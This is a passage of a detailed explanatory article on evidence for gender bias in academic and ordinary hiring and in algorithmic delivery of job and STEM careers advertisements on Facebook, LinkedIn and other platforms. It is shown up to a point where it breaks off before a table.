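Female professors favoured John as much as male professors did. Hostility doesn't seem to be the reason, since the professors liked Jennifer slightly more. But they thought her less competent, and once Moss-Racusin and colleagues controlled for that, the name had no significant effect on willingness to hire. (Their measure of competence in this analysis included the salary offer, which is really another outcome, so the experiment is better evidence that professors favoured John than of why they did.)

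Moss-Racusin and colleagues made the application ambiguous to leave room for bias. The student had two years of research experience and had co-authored a paper, but was not clearly outstanding. The researchers argue that most aspiring scientists have similarly ambiguous records.

The experiment used only one pair of names, John and Jennifer. They might differ in something other than gender, such as how common they are, and both suggest a white applicant. According to Jussim, reviewers at *Nature* raised these problems when he and other psychologists proposed to repeat the experiment. The sample was also small, which leaves the size of the effect uncertain. For willingness to hire, the 95% confidence interval for *d* runs from roughly 0.4 to 1.1 (calculated from the published figures). Chance alone is still a poor explanation, because if professors had no preference, a gap as large as the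 one observed would turn up in fewer than one in 10,000 such experiments.

### Finalists for a professorship

*National hiring experiments reveal 2:1 faculty preference for women* (Williams and Ceci, 2015) reports five experiments on hiring for tenure-track posts, which are junior professorships that can become permanent. The participants were 873 professors of biology, psychology, engineering and economics.

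In the main experiment, professors ranked three finalists. Two, a man and a woman, had both scored 9.5 out of 10, supposedly from colleagues who had read their work and interviewed them. The third was a decoy who had scored 9.3. To disguise the purpose, Williams and Ceci gave the finalists different personalities (one was "analytical, competitive", another "kind, socially-skilled") and swapped these between the man and the woman. Professors of both sexes in all four fields chose the woman about twice as often as the man, except for male economists, who had no preference.

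None of the 30 professors whom Williams and Ceci asked had suspected the purpose of the study, which makes it less likely that they gave the answer that made them look good. In another of the experiments, 127 professors each rated only one finalist, so they could not compare a man with a woman, and the woman still received higher scores than the man.

In a follow-up, *Women have substantial advantage in STEM faculty hiring*, Ceci and Williams (2015) showed 158 professors one woman rated 9.3 and two men rated 9.5, and the professors preferred the men. Another 94 professors saw one man rated 9.3 and two women rated 9.5, and preferred the women. The preference for women therefore seems to have applied only when candidates were equally qualified.

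Williams and Ceci concluded that efforts against sexism in hiring "appear to have succeeded". In-Mind's *Gender equity in science*, a post by psychologists, questions such a broad claim. The design gives some reason for doubt. In the 2012 experiment, the bias appeared in professors' judgments of competence. The main 2015 experiment gave professors that judgment as a score, so those who underrate women when reading a CV would have had little chance to do so. Williams and Ceci did repeat the experiment with full CVs, but with only 35 engineering professors. The candidates were also all finalists, so the result is weak evidence about bias at earlier stages.

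### What could reconcile the two results

Bias may appear when a candidate's ability is unclear. A meta-analysis by Koch and colleagues, which Ceci and Williams cite, supports this. In male-dominated jobs, evaluators favoured men by *d* = 0.29 when candidates were average or ambiguous, but by only 0.02 when candidates were clearly strong. Similarly, Steinpreis and colleagues (1999) found in an experiment that 238 psychology professors favoured a man with a junior record but had no preference when the record was strong enough for early tenure.

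The level of the post might also matter. A laboratory manager needs only a bachelor's degree, and universities may try harder to recruit women as professors. In a 2020 experiment by Eaton and colleagues, 251 professors rated applicants for postdoctoral posts, which come between a doctorate and a professorship. The physicists favoured men, and the biologists had no preference.

When Honeycutt, Lewis and colleagues repeated the 2012 experiment, professors favoured Jennifer, though by a smaller margin than the original professors had favoured John. Their paper, *Are STEM Faculty Biased Against Female Applicants?*, reports three studies that used the same materials with more than 1,100 professors from a wider range of STEM fields. The post was just as junior and the student just as ambiguous, so neither explanation fits the new result.

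Attitudes may have changed after the original study, or its six universities may have been unusual. Some professors may also have recognised the experiment, which was famous. Whatever the reason, the 2012 result is no longer good evidence of how American science professors in general treat women who apply for junior posts.

Most other experiments on professors agree with the 2015 result. *More Evidence of Biases Against Men than Against Women in Faculty Hiring*, by Jussim, a co-author of the replication, lists seven papers that found a preference for women, with 14,975 participants in total, and three that found a preference for men, with 616. The first total looks too high because it includes 9,054 participants for a 2025 study by Solga and colleagues, while *Organized Dogmatism Controls the Message about Gender Bias in the Academy* (Ceci and Williams, 2026) lists 1,882 for the same study.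 Using the lower number reduces the total to about 7,800, still more than twelve times the 616 in the other group. But most of the large studies were about professorships, so they can't rule out bias in other scientific jobs. The physicists in Eaton's experiment also remain an exception, in a field with few women.

### Real appointments

None of these professors would have to work with the person they chose. Records of real appointments avoid that problem. The US National Research Council collected data on hiring for tenure-track posts at 89 research universities between 1995 and 2003. Ceci and Williams report shares from these data that can be used to calculate a selection-rate ratio, where 1 means women and men were selected at equal rates.

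| Field | Women among applicants | Women among those offered posts | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 26% | 34% | 1.5 |
| Mathematics | 20% | 32% | 1.9 |
| Chemistry | 18% | 29% | 1.9 |
| Physics | 12% | 20% | 1.8 |
| Electrical engineering | 11% | 32% | 3.8 |

Most of these ratios are close to the two-to-one preference in the 2015 experiment, but they don't prove a preference. The women who applied may have been stronger candidates than the men, or may have applied only where they had a good chance, which would raise their success rate even if nobody favoured them. In a survey of new computer science professors from the same period, women had applied for 6 posts on average and received 0.55 offers per application, while men had applied for 25 and received 0.19 offers per application.

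The data are also more than twenty years old. In *Is Academia Biased Against White Men?*, Stewart-Williams (2026) describes a newer study from outside STEM. Desposato followed more than 400 political science doctoral students who looked for jobs in 2023. A year later, women and minority candidates were considerably more likely than non-minority men to have a tenure-track post, even after Desposato controlled for their publications and the rank of their doctoral programme.

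The Research Council's figures show that women's share falls sharply before universities choose between candidates. In chemistry, women earned 32% of doctorates but made up 18% of applicants for professorships. They received 29% of offers, which was above their share of applicants but slightly below their share of doctorates. In biology, women's share fell from 45% of doctorates to 26% of applicants.

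Plans for children explain part of this. Ceci and Williams cite a survey of postdoctoral researchers at the University of California. Among those who had no children and didn't plan to have any, about a fifth of the women and a fifth of the men had given up on becoming research professors. Among those who had a child after starting the post, 41% of women and 20% of men had given up. A university can therefore lose women because of how it organises careers, even if its hiring committees prefer them.

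### Applications to ordinary employers

To study hiring outside universities, researchers use correspondence studies, in which they send matched fictitious applications under different names to employers with real vacancies and count the replies. These studies usually measure only the first response, such as an invitation to interview.

Gender bias in hiring differs greatly between occupations. Galos and Coppock (2023), in *Gender composition predicts gender bias*, re-analysed experiments from more than 26 countries going back to 1983. Across 57 studies, women's rate of positive responses was on average 1.2 percentage points higher than men's, but women were at a disadvantage in male-dominated occupations, which tend to pay better, and at an advantage in female-dominated ones.

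Studies within single countries mostly agree. Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, combined 37 American studies from 1990 to 2022, covering 243,202 applications. They found no significant discrimination overall, but the sex ratio of the occupation again predicted the direction of bias, and results varied with the applicant's race. In Sweden, the field experiment *Gender discrimination in hiring* found a correlation of 0.78 between women's share of an occupation and their advantage in employers' responses, though an earlier Swedish study had found only a weak link.

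Results also vary by decade. In *On the trajectory of discrimination*, Schaerer and colleagues (2023) analysed 85 studies with 361,645 applications made between 1976 and 2020. In stereotypically male and mixed jobs, employers' preference for men disappeared and, if anything, slightly reversed from 2009 onwards. In stereotypically female jobs, the bias against men stayed about the same. They also asked scientists and members of the public to predict the results, and both groups expected more bias against women than there was.

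These findings seem to conflict over male-dominated jobs. One likely reason is that Galos and Coppock pooled four decades of data, so older discrimination counts towards their result. They also sorted occupations by their actual sex ratio, while Schaerer and colleagues grouped them by stereotype. A broad group of "male" jobs could have no bias on average even if the most male-dominated jobs in it still have some. Neither paper is enough to conclude that employers in engineering or computing now treat women equally everywhere, or that they still prefer men.

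### A joint review by researchers who disagreed

Hiring is one of several points at which a scientist's career depends on other people's judgment. *Exploring Gender Bias in Six Key Domains of Academic Science* (Ceci, Kahn and Williams, 2023) reviewed evidence from 2000 to 2020 on gender bias at six of these points for tenure-track academics. Kahn had disagreed with Ceci and Williams about how much bias there was. The three worked for almost five years in an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents try to agree on what the evidence supports.

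| Area | Finding |
|---|---|
| Hiring | Advantage for women |
| Grants | Near parity in the United States; men ahead in Europe and Canada |
| Journal acceptances | No significant difference across 410,504 submissions |
| Recommendation letters | No difference in letters written after 2000 |
| Teaching ratings | Lower for women, though their students learn as much |
| Salary | Women earn 3.6% less after controls, against the 18% that people often quote |

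Women's advantage in hiring was clearest in mathematics-heavy fields. In the life sciences, psychology and the social sciences, women with doctorates were as likely as men to become assistant professors, or slightly less likely.

The salary figure may understate the problem because it is adjusted for academic rank. If universities promote women more slowly than equally good men, comparing women only with men of the same rank removes the effect of slow promotion on pay. The review also leaves out jobs off the tenure track, as PsyPost's *Study challenges the conventional wisdom about anti-women gender biases in STEM* points out. These include laboratory manager and postdoctoral jobs, which were the subject of two of the three experiments in which professors favoured men.

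Two commentaries published with the review mainly discussed what it had not measured. Preston argued that the rigid timetable of academic careers still drives women out, even if universities reward their work fairly. Garr-Schultz and colleagues pointed to "masculine defaults", meaning that universities reward traits like self-promotion and competitiveness. A committee could apply such a standard identically to both sexes and still select fewer women. An experiment with matched CVs would not detect this effect or a penalty for career breaks.

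Ceci and Williams think the public has a distorted picture of the research, and that fear of bias could itself keep women out of science. Researchers did cite the 2012 experiment about seven times as often as the 2015 one between 2015 and 2020, according to *What We Leave Out When We Talk About Sexism in Science* (Stewart-Williams, 2026).

### What software could learn from past decisions

The evidence suggests that whether a hiring program learns to prefer men depends on which past decisions it is trained on. Suppose an employer trains a screening program on its records since 1980 for both engineers and nurses, and its recruiters behaved like the average employer in these studies. The program could learn a penalty for women in engineering from the older records, and a penalty for men in nursing from all of them. If it gives every year equal weight, it could bring back a bias against female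 engineers that the recruiters had dropped by 2009. Training only on recent records would help the female engineers but not the male nurses.

If the program doesn't take the occupation into account, the two penalties partly cancel out. An auditor who checked only overall selection rates might then find nothing wrong, even though the program could be giving women a small advantage in nursing, where they don't need it, and correcting nothing in engineering.

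The result also depends on whether the program learns from everyone who applied or only from those who succeeded. Using the Research Council's proportions, suppose a physics department has 1,000 applicants, of whom 120 are women, and makes 50 offers, of which 10 go to women. A program trained to predict which applicants receive offers could learn to favour women, because 8.3% of women received one, compared with 4.5% of men. A program trained to look for people who resemble past recruits could learn to favour men from the same committee's decisions, because 80% of the recruits were men.

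## One STEM careers advertisement in 191 countries

Advertising platforms now have a large influence on which jobs women hear about and can therefore apply for. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) advertised a small careers website on Facebook in 191 countries. Their advertisement was a picture with the words "Information about STEM careers", and they asked Facebook to show it to adults of both sexes. Facebook showed it about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women.

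Lambrecht and Tucker published the study in *Management Science* in 2019. They explain that shops compete to reach women, which makes women more expensive to advertise to, so an algorithm that minimises cost shows the advertisement to more men. Their explanation does not involve women's interest in science or prejudice about it.

### How an advertising auction works

Facebook holds an auction almost every time it has a space to fill. The advertiser has already chosen an audience and the most it will pay for a click. When someone in that audience loads a page, the platform predicts how likely that person is to respond to each competing advertisement. It then ranks them. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta, Facebook's owner, uses:

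total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The "action" is what the advertiser wants the user to do, such as click on the advertisement. The advertisement with the highest total value wins the space. The platform multiplies the bid by the action rate because an advertiser who pays per click pays nothing when the user ignores the advertisement.

Suppose the careers website bids 20 cents a click for everyone, and a woman has a 0.2% chance of clicking and a man 0.15%. Leaving the advertisement's quality aside, it is worth 40 cents per thousand showings to women and 30 cents per thousand to men. If a clothes shop's advertisement is worth 50 cents per thousand showings to women and 25 cents per thousand to men, the shop wins the space on the woman's page and the careers website wins the space on the man's, even though the woman was more likely to click the careers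 advertisement.

This crowding out can happen even when all advertisers bid the same amount for women. *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions*, a 2019 paper, gives an example in which two advertisers each have $30 and bid $1 per showing, but one wants only women and the other wants everyone. The second advertiser wins every man unopposed and, on average, half of the women. After 20 men and 20 women have visited, it has spent its whole budget on 20 men and 10 women, although it bid the same for both.

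### What Facebook delivered

Lambrecht and Tucker ran a separate, identical campaign in each country, starting with a maximum bid of 20 cents. They paused a campaign at the end of the day it passed 5,000 viewers. In 29 countries, mostly wealthy ones, the campaign hadn't reached that many within a week, so they raised the bid to as much as 60 cents. To check whether the advertisement itself appealed more to men, they asked 152 Americans to rate how likely they would be to click on it, from 1 to 5. Men averaged 2.05 and women 2.11.

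| Age | Showings to men | Showings to women | Women's share | Men's click rate | Women's click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 46.5% | 0.155% | 0.180% |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 42.8% | 0.132% | 0.153% |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 40.7% | 0.121% | 0.169% |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 42.2% | 0.134% | 0.184% |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 45.7% | 0.153% | 0.206% |
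| 65+ | 192,317 | 153,470 | 44.4% | 0.160% | 0.209% |
| All | 2,531,798 | 1,983,915 | 43.9% | 0.141% | 0.177% |

The gap was widest between the ages of 25 and 54. Women clicked more often than men at every age. (Lambrecht and Tucker quote click rates of 0.131% for men and 0.167% for women, which are averages across campaigns. The last row of the table pools all the showings.)

Counting people instead of showings makes the gap wider, because the women who saw the advertisement tended to see it more often than the men did. In an average age group in an average country, it reached roughly 730 men and 500 women (calculated from the published regression), so women were about 41% of the people reached.

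Whether 44% of showings is a skew depends on what share of the people Facebook could have shown the advertisement to were women. Lambrecht and Tucker report that, worldwide, women are 59% of active users but have only 44% of profiles. The showings were therefore skewed relative to active users but not relative to profiles, though the number of people reached was skewed even relative to profiles.

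Neither figure is quite the right baseline, because the test aimed for a similar number of viewers in every country, regardless of how many people there use Facebook. *New tool using Facebook data shows worldwide gender gap*, from the Madrid university UC3M, reports that men use Facebook far more than women in Chad, Yemen and Bangladesh, while women in Spain and the United States are slightly more likely than men to use it. Countries where far more men use Facebook could explain part of the gap in who saw the advertisement, but they can't explain why men also saw more of the similar advertisements that Lambrecht and Tucker later ran on three other platforms, only in the United States.

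### Did the algorithm learn from clicks?

Women who saw the advertisement clicked on it more often than men did. Lambrecht and Tucker therefore reject the explanation that an algorithm maximising clicks learned to show it to men because women rarely clicked on advertisements like it. Facebook also did not lack women with a relevant interest, since in the United States it listed 33 million women and 26 million men as interested in science or engineering.

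But the click rates can't rule this explanation out. They are averages over the women the algorithm chose, while its next choice depends on how the next woman would behave. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality, and it is well known from research on lending. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) gives the example of a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Borrowers in one group repay 71% of the time and those in another 64%, because the first group contains more very safe borrowers. These averages alone would suggest that the bank was stricter with the first group, even though it applied the same rule to both.

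The same thing could happen with a careers advertisement. Suppose the algorithm can choose from 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and shows the advertisement to anyone with more than a 0.1% chance of clicking.

| Chance of clicking | Women | Men | Sees the advertisement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 400 | 400 | yes |
| 0.11% | 0 | 400 | yes |
| 0.05% | 600 | 200 | no |

In a hypothetical case, twice as many men as women see the advertisement. The women who see it click 0.2% of the time and the men 0.155%, but the next woman to be shown it would click only 0.05% of the time. The algorithm has favoured men purely because of their clicks, not because of price. Lambrecht and Tucker's data would look much the same in this case.

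Their own explanation also predicts a higher click rate among women. If rival bids for women are higher, the careers advertisement wins the auction only when a woman is unusually likely to click. The click rates are therefore consistent with either explanation.

Lambrecht and Tucker also considered whether Facebook might aim for the same number of clicks from every group by showing the advertisement less often to groups more likely to click. They found no sign of this, because the number of clicks varied a lot between age groups. But that comparison doesn't test for balancing between the sexes. Men and women clicked almost the same number of times overall (3,570 and 3,507), and their totals were also fairly close within each age group. This may be a coincidence, and there is no other evidence that Facebook had such a policy.

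Randomly choosing who sees the advertisement would show whether the next woman to see it would respond like the women who already have, but advertisers can't easily do that. Braun and Schwartz explain in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (2024) that even the platforms' own tools for comparing advertisements show each one to a different mix of users, chosen by an algorithm. The response rates therefore depend on both the advertisement and who saw it. This is why Lambrecht and Tucker call their study a "field test" rather than a field experiment.

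### Did it learn from national culture?

An algorithm might also have learned a country's attitudes from earlier campaigns there, for example if employers had mostly advertised technical jobs to men. If so, the gap should be wider in countries where women have fewer opportunities. Lambrecht and Tucker tested this with World Bank data on women's employment, their primary and secondary education, and an index of equal treatment. Neither these measures nor national income significantly predicted the gap in the number of people reached.

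This test is weak. It compared countries above the median with all others, including those with no data. The equality index covered only 42 countries, so about 150 countries counted as "not high" without evidence. Counting showings instead of people also changes the results. The gap is then significantly wider in countries where more women work, and significantly narrower where more women have secondary education. A single cultural explanation would have difficulty accounting for both results, and because several measures were tested, one or both could be chance.

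A comparison between countries would also miss any stereotype the countries share. If Facebook's algorithm had learned from worldwide data that men respond to engineering advertisements, it could have applied that pattern everywhere, and the gap would look similar in Sweden and Pakistan.

### Did other advertisers crowd it out?

The prices the careers website paid show no sign of crowding out. A click cost 12.086 cents on average from a man and 12.087 cents from a woman. But the website had the same maximum bid for both sexes, and it paid nothing in the auctions it lost. If women were too expensive to reach, the evidence would be in those lost auctions, which an advertiser can't see.

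Lambrecht and Tucker therefore collected the bids that Facebook recommended for each age group and sex in each country. The average recommended bid was 45 cents, and bids for women were about 5 cents higher than for men. Their regression also gives the difference by age.

| Age | Extra recommended bid for women (calculated) | Women's share of showings |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 2 cents | 46.5% |
| 25–34 | 13 cents | 42.8% |
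| 35–44 | 10 cents | 40.7% |
| 45–54 | 3 cents | 42.2% |
| 55+ | 8 cents | 45.1% |

Up to the age of 44, the pattern is roughly what crowding out predicts, with women seeing fewer advertisements where they cost more to reach. The older groups do not fit that prediction. Women aged 45 to 54 cost only slightly more to reach than men but saw far fewer advertisements, while women over 55 cost much more to reach and saw nearly as large a share as the youngest women. The estimates for single age groups are imprecise, so this mismatch could be noise.

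IMDEA Networks (2024), a research institute in Madrid, reports that a later analysis of more than 4.5 million Facebook audiences in 187 countries and 40 territories also found that advertisers systematically pay more to reach women, especially in highly developed countries. If crowding out explains why the ad was shown to fewer women than men, that gap should also be greatest in highly developed countries. Lambrecht and Tucker found no such difference, though their crude division of countries may have hidden it.

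Lambrecht and Tucker point to spending as a reason that ads cost more to show to women. They cite an estimate that women control $4.3 trillion of the $5.9 trillion that American consumers spend. They also used data from a large retailer of household goods, such as picture frames and coat racks, which had run identical campaigns for men and for women. Among people who clicked, women were more likely than men to put something in their shopping cart, and the difference was largest among younger people. A click from a woman was therefore worth more to this retailer. However, the data cover only one retailer, and people don't always buy what they put in their carts.

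Scarcity is a rival explanation of advertising prices. *Why advertisers pay more to reach viewers who watch less*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), describes a model in which groups that spend little time on a medium cost more to reach there, whatever they spend on goods. The model explains about 35% of the differences in what television and online advertisers pay to reach different groups. It doesn't seem to explain women's price on Facebook, since women there are, if anything, more active than men. If it did, the careers advertisement would still reach fewer women because of their higher price, but shops' interest in their spending would not be the reason for that price.

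Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on other advertisers' bids "suggestive rather than conclusive" because they couldn't observe the algorithm. That seems right, since they showed that advertising to women cost more and that women saw the advertisement less, but not that the higher price caused women to see it less.

### Google, Instagram and Twitter

Lambrecht and Tucker repeated the test on three other platforms, in the United States only and with budgets of between $100 and $181.

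| Platform | Showings to women | Showings to men | Women's share | Women's click rate | Men's click rate | Cost, women | Cost, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google display network | 26,817 | 38,000 | 41% | 1.71% | 0.97% | $0.20 per click | $0.19 per click |
| Instagram | 1,560 | 9,595 | 14% | 0.27% | 0.59% | $1.74 per click | $0.95 per click |
| Twitter | 52,363 | 66,243 | 44% | not available | not available | $31 in total | $46.84 in total |

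Men saw more of the advertising on all three, but the details don't all point to price. On Google, the difference in cost was a single cent. Google also required the researchers to choose keywords, and they used terms like "engineering careers", so men may have been the majority of the audience from the start. (The table leaves out the 13% of Google showings where the user's sex was unknown.)

Instagram had by far the largest skew, and it was the only platform where men clicked more than women. Lambrecht and Tucker accept that this difference may have made the skew worse there. But women's click rate on Instagram is based on only about four clicks, so it is a very rough estimate.

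On Twitter, showing the ad to women cost less, at about 59 cents per thousand showings compared with 71 cents for men. Twitter charged for each "engagement", such as a click or a retweet, so the figure could be lower because women engaged less, not because they cost less to reach. Either way, the Twitter result doesn't support the claim that men saw the ad more because they were cheaper to reach.

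Two more recent campaigns give some evidence that clicks and prices both matter. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, worked with a US state agency that had run both campaigns on Google Search in 2024 to advertise support for small businesses. The campaigns differed only in whether the agency told Google to maximise clicks or "conversions", meaning further clicks within the agency's website. Among users whose sex Google had inferred, men received 55.0% of showings in the click campaign and 48.6% in the conversion campaign. Men clicked more often in the click campaign, and women were slightly more likely to convert in the conversion campaign. If price were all that mattered, both campaigns should have favoured men.

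Corpus and Koenecke then ran separate campaigns for women and men with equal budgets. When the goal was clicks, men still received 52.2% of showings, because each showing to a woman cost about 10% more (calculated from the shares of spending and showings). The researchers couldn't isolate the cause of the original skew because Google's auctions are as opaque as Facebook's.

### A gap that may not come from STEM

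If Lambrecht and Tucker are right, women see less information about STEM because shops value women's attention, regardless of women's share of STEM jobs. Facebook would have shown the advertisement to more men than women even if most engineers were women. Tucker makes the same point in Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, where she expects the same problem with advertisements for housing, insurance or jobs in banking. A hospital's advertisements for nurses would also reach disproportionately few women, but this would reduce the gender imbalance in nursing.

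Facebook's algorithm would then be neither copying the gap in STEM nor exaggerating it. Women accounted for 44% of the advertisement's showings and 35% of STEM graduates, so the gap was smaller among showings than among graduates, but only by accident.

Common remedies for biased software would do little about crowding out. Training the algorithm on balanced data about scientists wouldn't change what shops bid. Publishing its code wouldn't help much either, because, as Lambrecht and Tucker point out, a regulator would find only a program that tries to keep advertisers' costs down. They contrast their result with the economist Gary Becker's argument that competition limits discrimination. In Becker's account, employers who don't discriminate gain an advantage by hiring undervalued people at lower wages. Here women miss out because ads cost more to show to them, so competition makes the problem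 worse.

Replying to the study, Rob Goldman, then Facebook's vice president of ads, told Scientific American that a campaign may reach more men or more women because of "how people respond" or because of demand from other advertisers. Crowding out by other advertisers should push every advertisement towards men, while learning from clicks should push an advertisement for engineers towards men and one for nurses towards women. Researchers can test this by running two job advertisements at the same time for the same audience, so that both face the same competition.

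Lambrecht and Tucker counted how often the advertisement was shown and clicked. Nobody knows whether any of the roughly 7,000 clicks led to a degree or a job, so none of this shows how much advertising contributes to the gap in STEM.

### The campaign Facebook refused

An advertiser could try to reach equal numbers of women and men by running a separate campaign for each and spending more on the women's. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried this with the same advertisement, Facebook rejected it because its rules, meant to comply with US federal discrimination law, forbade employment advertisements aimed at one sex. A shop could still target women and raise the price of advertising to them, but a careers website could not target women to compensate. According to Tucker, a larger budget would not solve the problem either, because it would buy more showings to both sexes in the same proportions.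 Dutch and French bodies have since ruled on the separate question of what the law requires of the platform itself.

US advertisers still can't target job advertisements by sex. Corpus and Koenecke could split their campaign only because it promoted business support, which the restriction doesn't cover. Meta introduced its own correction after a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing advertisements, and has voluntarily extended it to jobs. The system adjusts an advertiser's bids during a campaign to bring the mix of people who see the advertisement closer to the mix who could have seen it.

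Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of advertisements with and without this correction. It mainly reduced racial imbalances, since most imbalances by sex were already small. But the average advertisement reached 9.8% fewer people, and each person cost 12% more to reach. The correction seemed much weaker for advertisements labelled as jobs than for those labelled as housing, though the researchers tested this only for race, using a single advertisement for a hair product.

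The settlement also measures balance in showings rather than people. Imana and colleagues note that an advertisement would count as perfectly balanced if 100 men saw it once each and one woman saw it 100 times. In the STEM careers test, women who saw the advertisement tended to see it more times than men did, so balancing the showings would still have left more men than women seeing it. Imana and colleagues found that splitting the budget between groups reached more people in every group than Meta's correction did, and at a lower cost, but US job advertisers are not allowed to use that method.

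## Paired job advertisements on Facebook and LinkedIn

An outsider who sees a job advertisement reach more men than women can't tell why. The platform may have steered it towards men, more men may have been online that day, or shops may have outbid the employer to reach women. Running a second advertisement helps to separate these explanations. The researcher gives both advertisements the same audience, budget and bidding rules and starts them at the same time, so both compete for the same users against the same bidders.

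Suppose women are half the audience but expensive to reach, so that with this budget, price alone would lower their share of any advertisement's viewers to about 42%. If an advertisement for engineers reaches 30% women and one for nurses reaches 70%, comparing either number with 50% would mix up the effects of price and the platform's own choices. Comparing the two advertisements with each other mostly avoids this problem, because prices and time online affect both. The 40-point difference between them should therefore come from how the platform treats their content.

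### Eleven jobs on Facebook

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues developed this method and tried it on Facebook. They first ran one advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50 to check whether budget affects who sees it. The audience was more than 55% men for the cheapest campaigns and less than 45% men for the most expensive. This supports Lambrecht and Tucker's price explanation for the STEM careers advertisement, since a larger budget can win more of the expensive auctions to show advertisements to women. It also counts against Tucker's view that a larger budget would buy more showings in the same proportions of men and women.

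They then held the budget constant and advertised eleven jobs: doctor, nurse, lawyer, AI developer, lumberjack, taxi driver, janitor, secretary, preschool teacher, supermarket clerk and restaurant cashier. Each job had five versions with different photographs. Four showed a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman, and the fifth showed nobody. All the advertisements ran for 24 hours and targeted the same list of about 1.8 million North Carolina voters.

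The audience was 90% men for the lumber advertisements, 85% women for the supermarket ones, and more than 65% women for the janitor ones. The sex ratio differed significantly in most of the 55 possible pairs of the eleven jobs, even after Ali and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

The method doesn't completely remove the effect of price. If one advertisement appeals more to everyone, Facebook's formula gives it a higher value in every auction, which has the same effect as a higher bid. It would then win more of the expensive auctions for women, even if the software predicted no difference between the sexes. The budget test gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be, since raising the budget fiftyfold moved the sex ratio by a little over 10 percentage points. Price can't plausibly explain the 75-point difference between the lumber and supermarket audiences, though it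 might explain some of the smaller gaps.

### Pictures that only software could see

Ali and colleagues tested whether Facebook's software learned who responded to each advertisement while it was running or predicted who would respond before anyone had seen it. They used advertisements for bodybuilding and cosmetics. With only a link and a blank picture, the bodybuilding advertisement reached an audience that was 48% men, and the cosmetics advertisement reached one that was 40% men. Adding text and a headline changed little. With the picture added, the bodybuilding audience was more than 75% men and the cosmetics audience was more than 90% women.

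The skew was there from the start of the campaign. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the sex ratios reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not noticeably changed.

In one test, Ali and colleagues took five pictures that they expected to interest men and five that they expected to interest women, and made copies that were 98% transparent. The copies looked like white squares to people on Facebook, but the files still contained the pictures. The researchers ran ads with these copies alongside ads with the visible pictures and ads with truly blank squares, all with identical text.

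When the audience was all adult users in the United States, men made up about 60% of the people reached by the "masculine" pictures and about 45% of those reached by the "feminine" ones, whether or not the pictures were visible to people. In a smaller audience, the difference was only 4 percentage points but still statistically significant.

Both pictures looked like white squares, so users could not have responded to them differently. Facebook must have classified the pictures automatically and used the result to decide who saw them, so the skew cannot have come only from users' reactions to these particular advertisements.

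The test doesn't rule out learning from earlier clicks. Software that predicts responses most likely bases its predictions on past responses to similar pictures. Men may in fact have been more likely to click on the "masculine" pictures, which would make the predictions accurate. The test is also only indirect evidence about the job advertisements. These differed in text, headline, picture and link, so Ali and colleagues couldn't say which of these had produced the skew.

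### Qualifications as a defence

Facebook could have replied that it showed lumber jobs to men because more men were qualified for them. Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination, allows advertisers to prefer people who have the qualifications a job requires. It is unclear whether the law applies to advertising platforms, but if it does, a platform could use this exception to defend a skew in who sees a job ad.

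In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested that defence by pairing advertisements for jobs that need similar qualifications at employers whose staff have different sex ratios. Software that uses only qualifications should show both advertisements to the same mix of men and women. If it has learned to associate an employer with one sex, the mix should differ.

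| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (pizza), 2% | Instacart (groceries), over 50% |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (computer chips), 19% | Netflix (video streaming), 35% |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (cars), 17.9% | Reeds Jewelers, 62% |

Some of these percentages are rough. The Domino's figure comes from a pay report on British stores, although the vacancy was in North Carolina. Nvidia's figure covers all its staff, while Netflix's covers only technical staff. The sales figures are national averages for car dealerships and jewellery shops. This is less of a problem because the experiment only requires that one employer in each pair has a clearly higher share of women than the other.

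Imana and colleagues ran the advertisements on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021. Each linked to a real vacancy, used a neutral picture such as the company's logo, and had a budget of $50. They asked both platforms to find people likely to apply or click, as an employer probably would. They repeated every pair with three audiences of North Carolina voters, each roughly half women.

Facebook tells advertisers the sex of the people who see an advertisement. LinkedIn doesn't, but it does report their county. The researchers therefore uploaded lists containing only men from half of the state's counties and only women from the other half, and inferred each viewer's sex from the county. In some audiences they swapped the halves, so that differences between counties would not be mistaken for differences between the sexes.

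### Facebook's skew and LinkedIn's lack of one

The right comparison group consists of people who are in the advertiser's audience, qualified for the job and online while the advertisements run. An outsider can't count this group, but it is the same for both advertisements in a pair, so women should make up the same share of viewers for each. To check whether a difference could be chance, Imana and colleagues calculated

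*Z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)],

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are women's shares of the showings of each advertisement, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of showings, and *s* is women's share of all the showings combined. If the platform treats the two alike, *Z* will be further from zero than 1.96 only about 5% of the time.

On Facebook, all nine trials (three pairs, each with three audiences) showed a significant skew. It followed the sex ratios of the workforces, so relatively more women saw the advertisements for Instacart, Netflix and Reeds. For the sales jobs, *Z* was at least 11 in every trial. If each advertisement were shown 3,000 times, a *Z* of 11 would mean a gap of about 14 percentage points.

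The test assumes that showings are independent, which isn't quite true if some people see an advertisement several times. But even if everyone saw it four times, a *Z* of 11 would fall only to about 5.5, so chance would still be a very poor explanation.

On LinkedIn, eight of the nine trials showed no significant skew. The table gives the counts for one audience, excluding showings for which LinkedIn did not report the county. The shares and *Z* are calculated from these counts, and a positive *Z* means the skew was in the same direction as the difference between the workforces.

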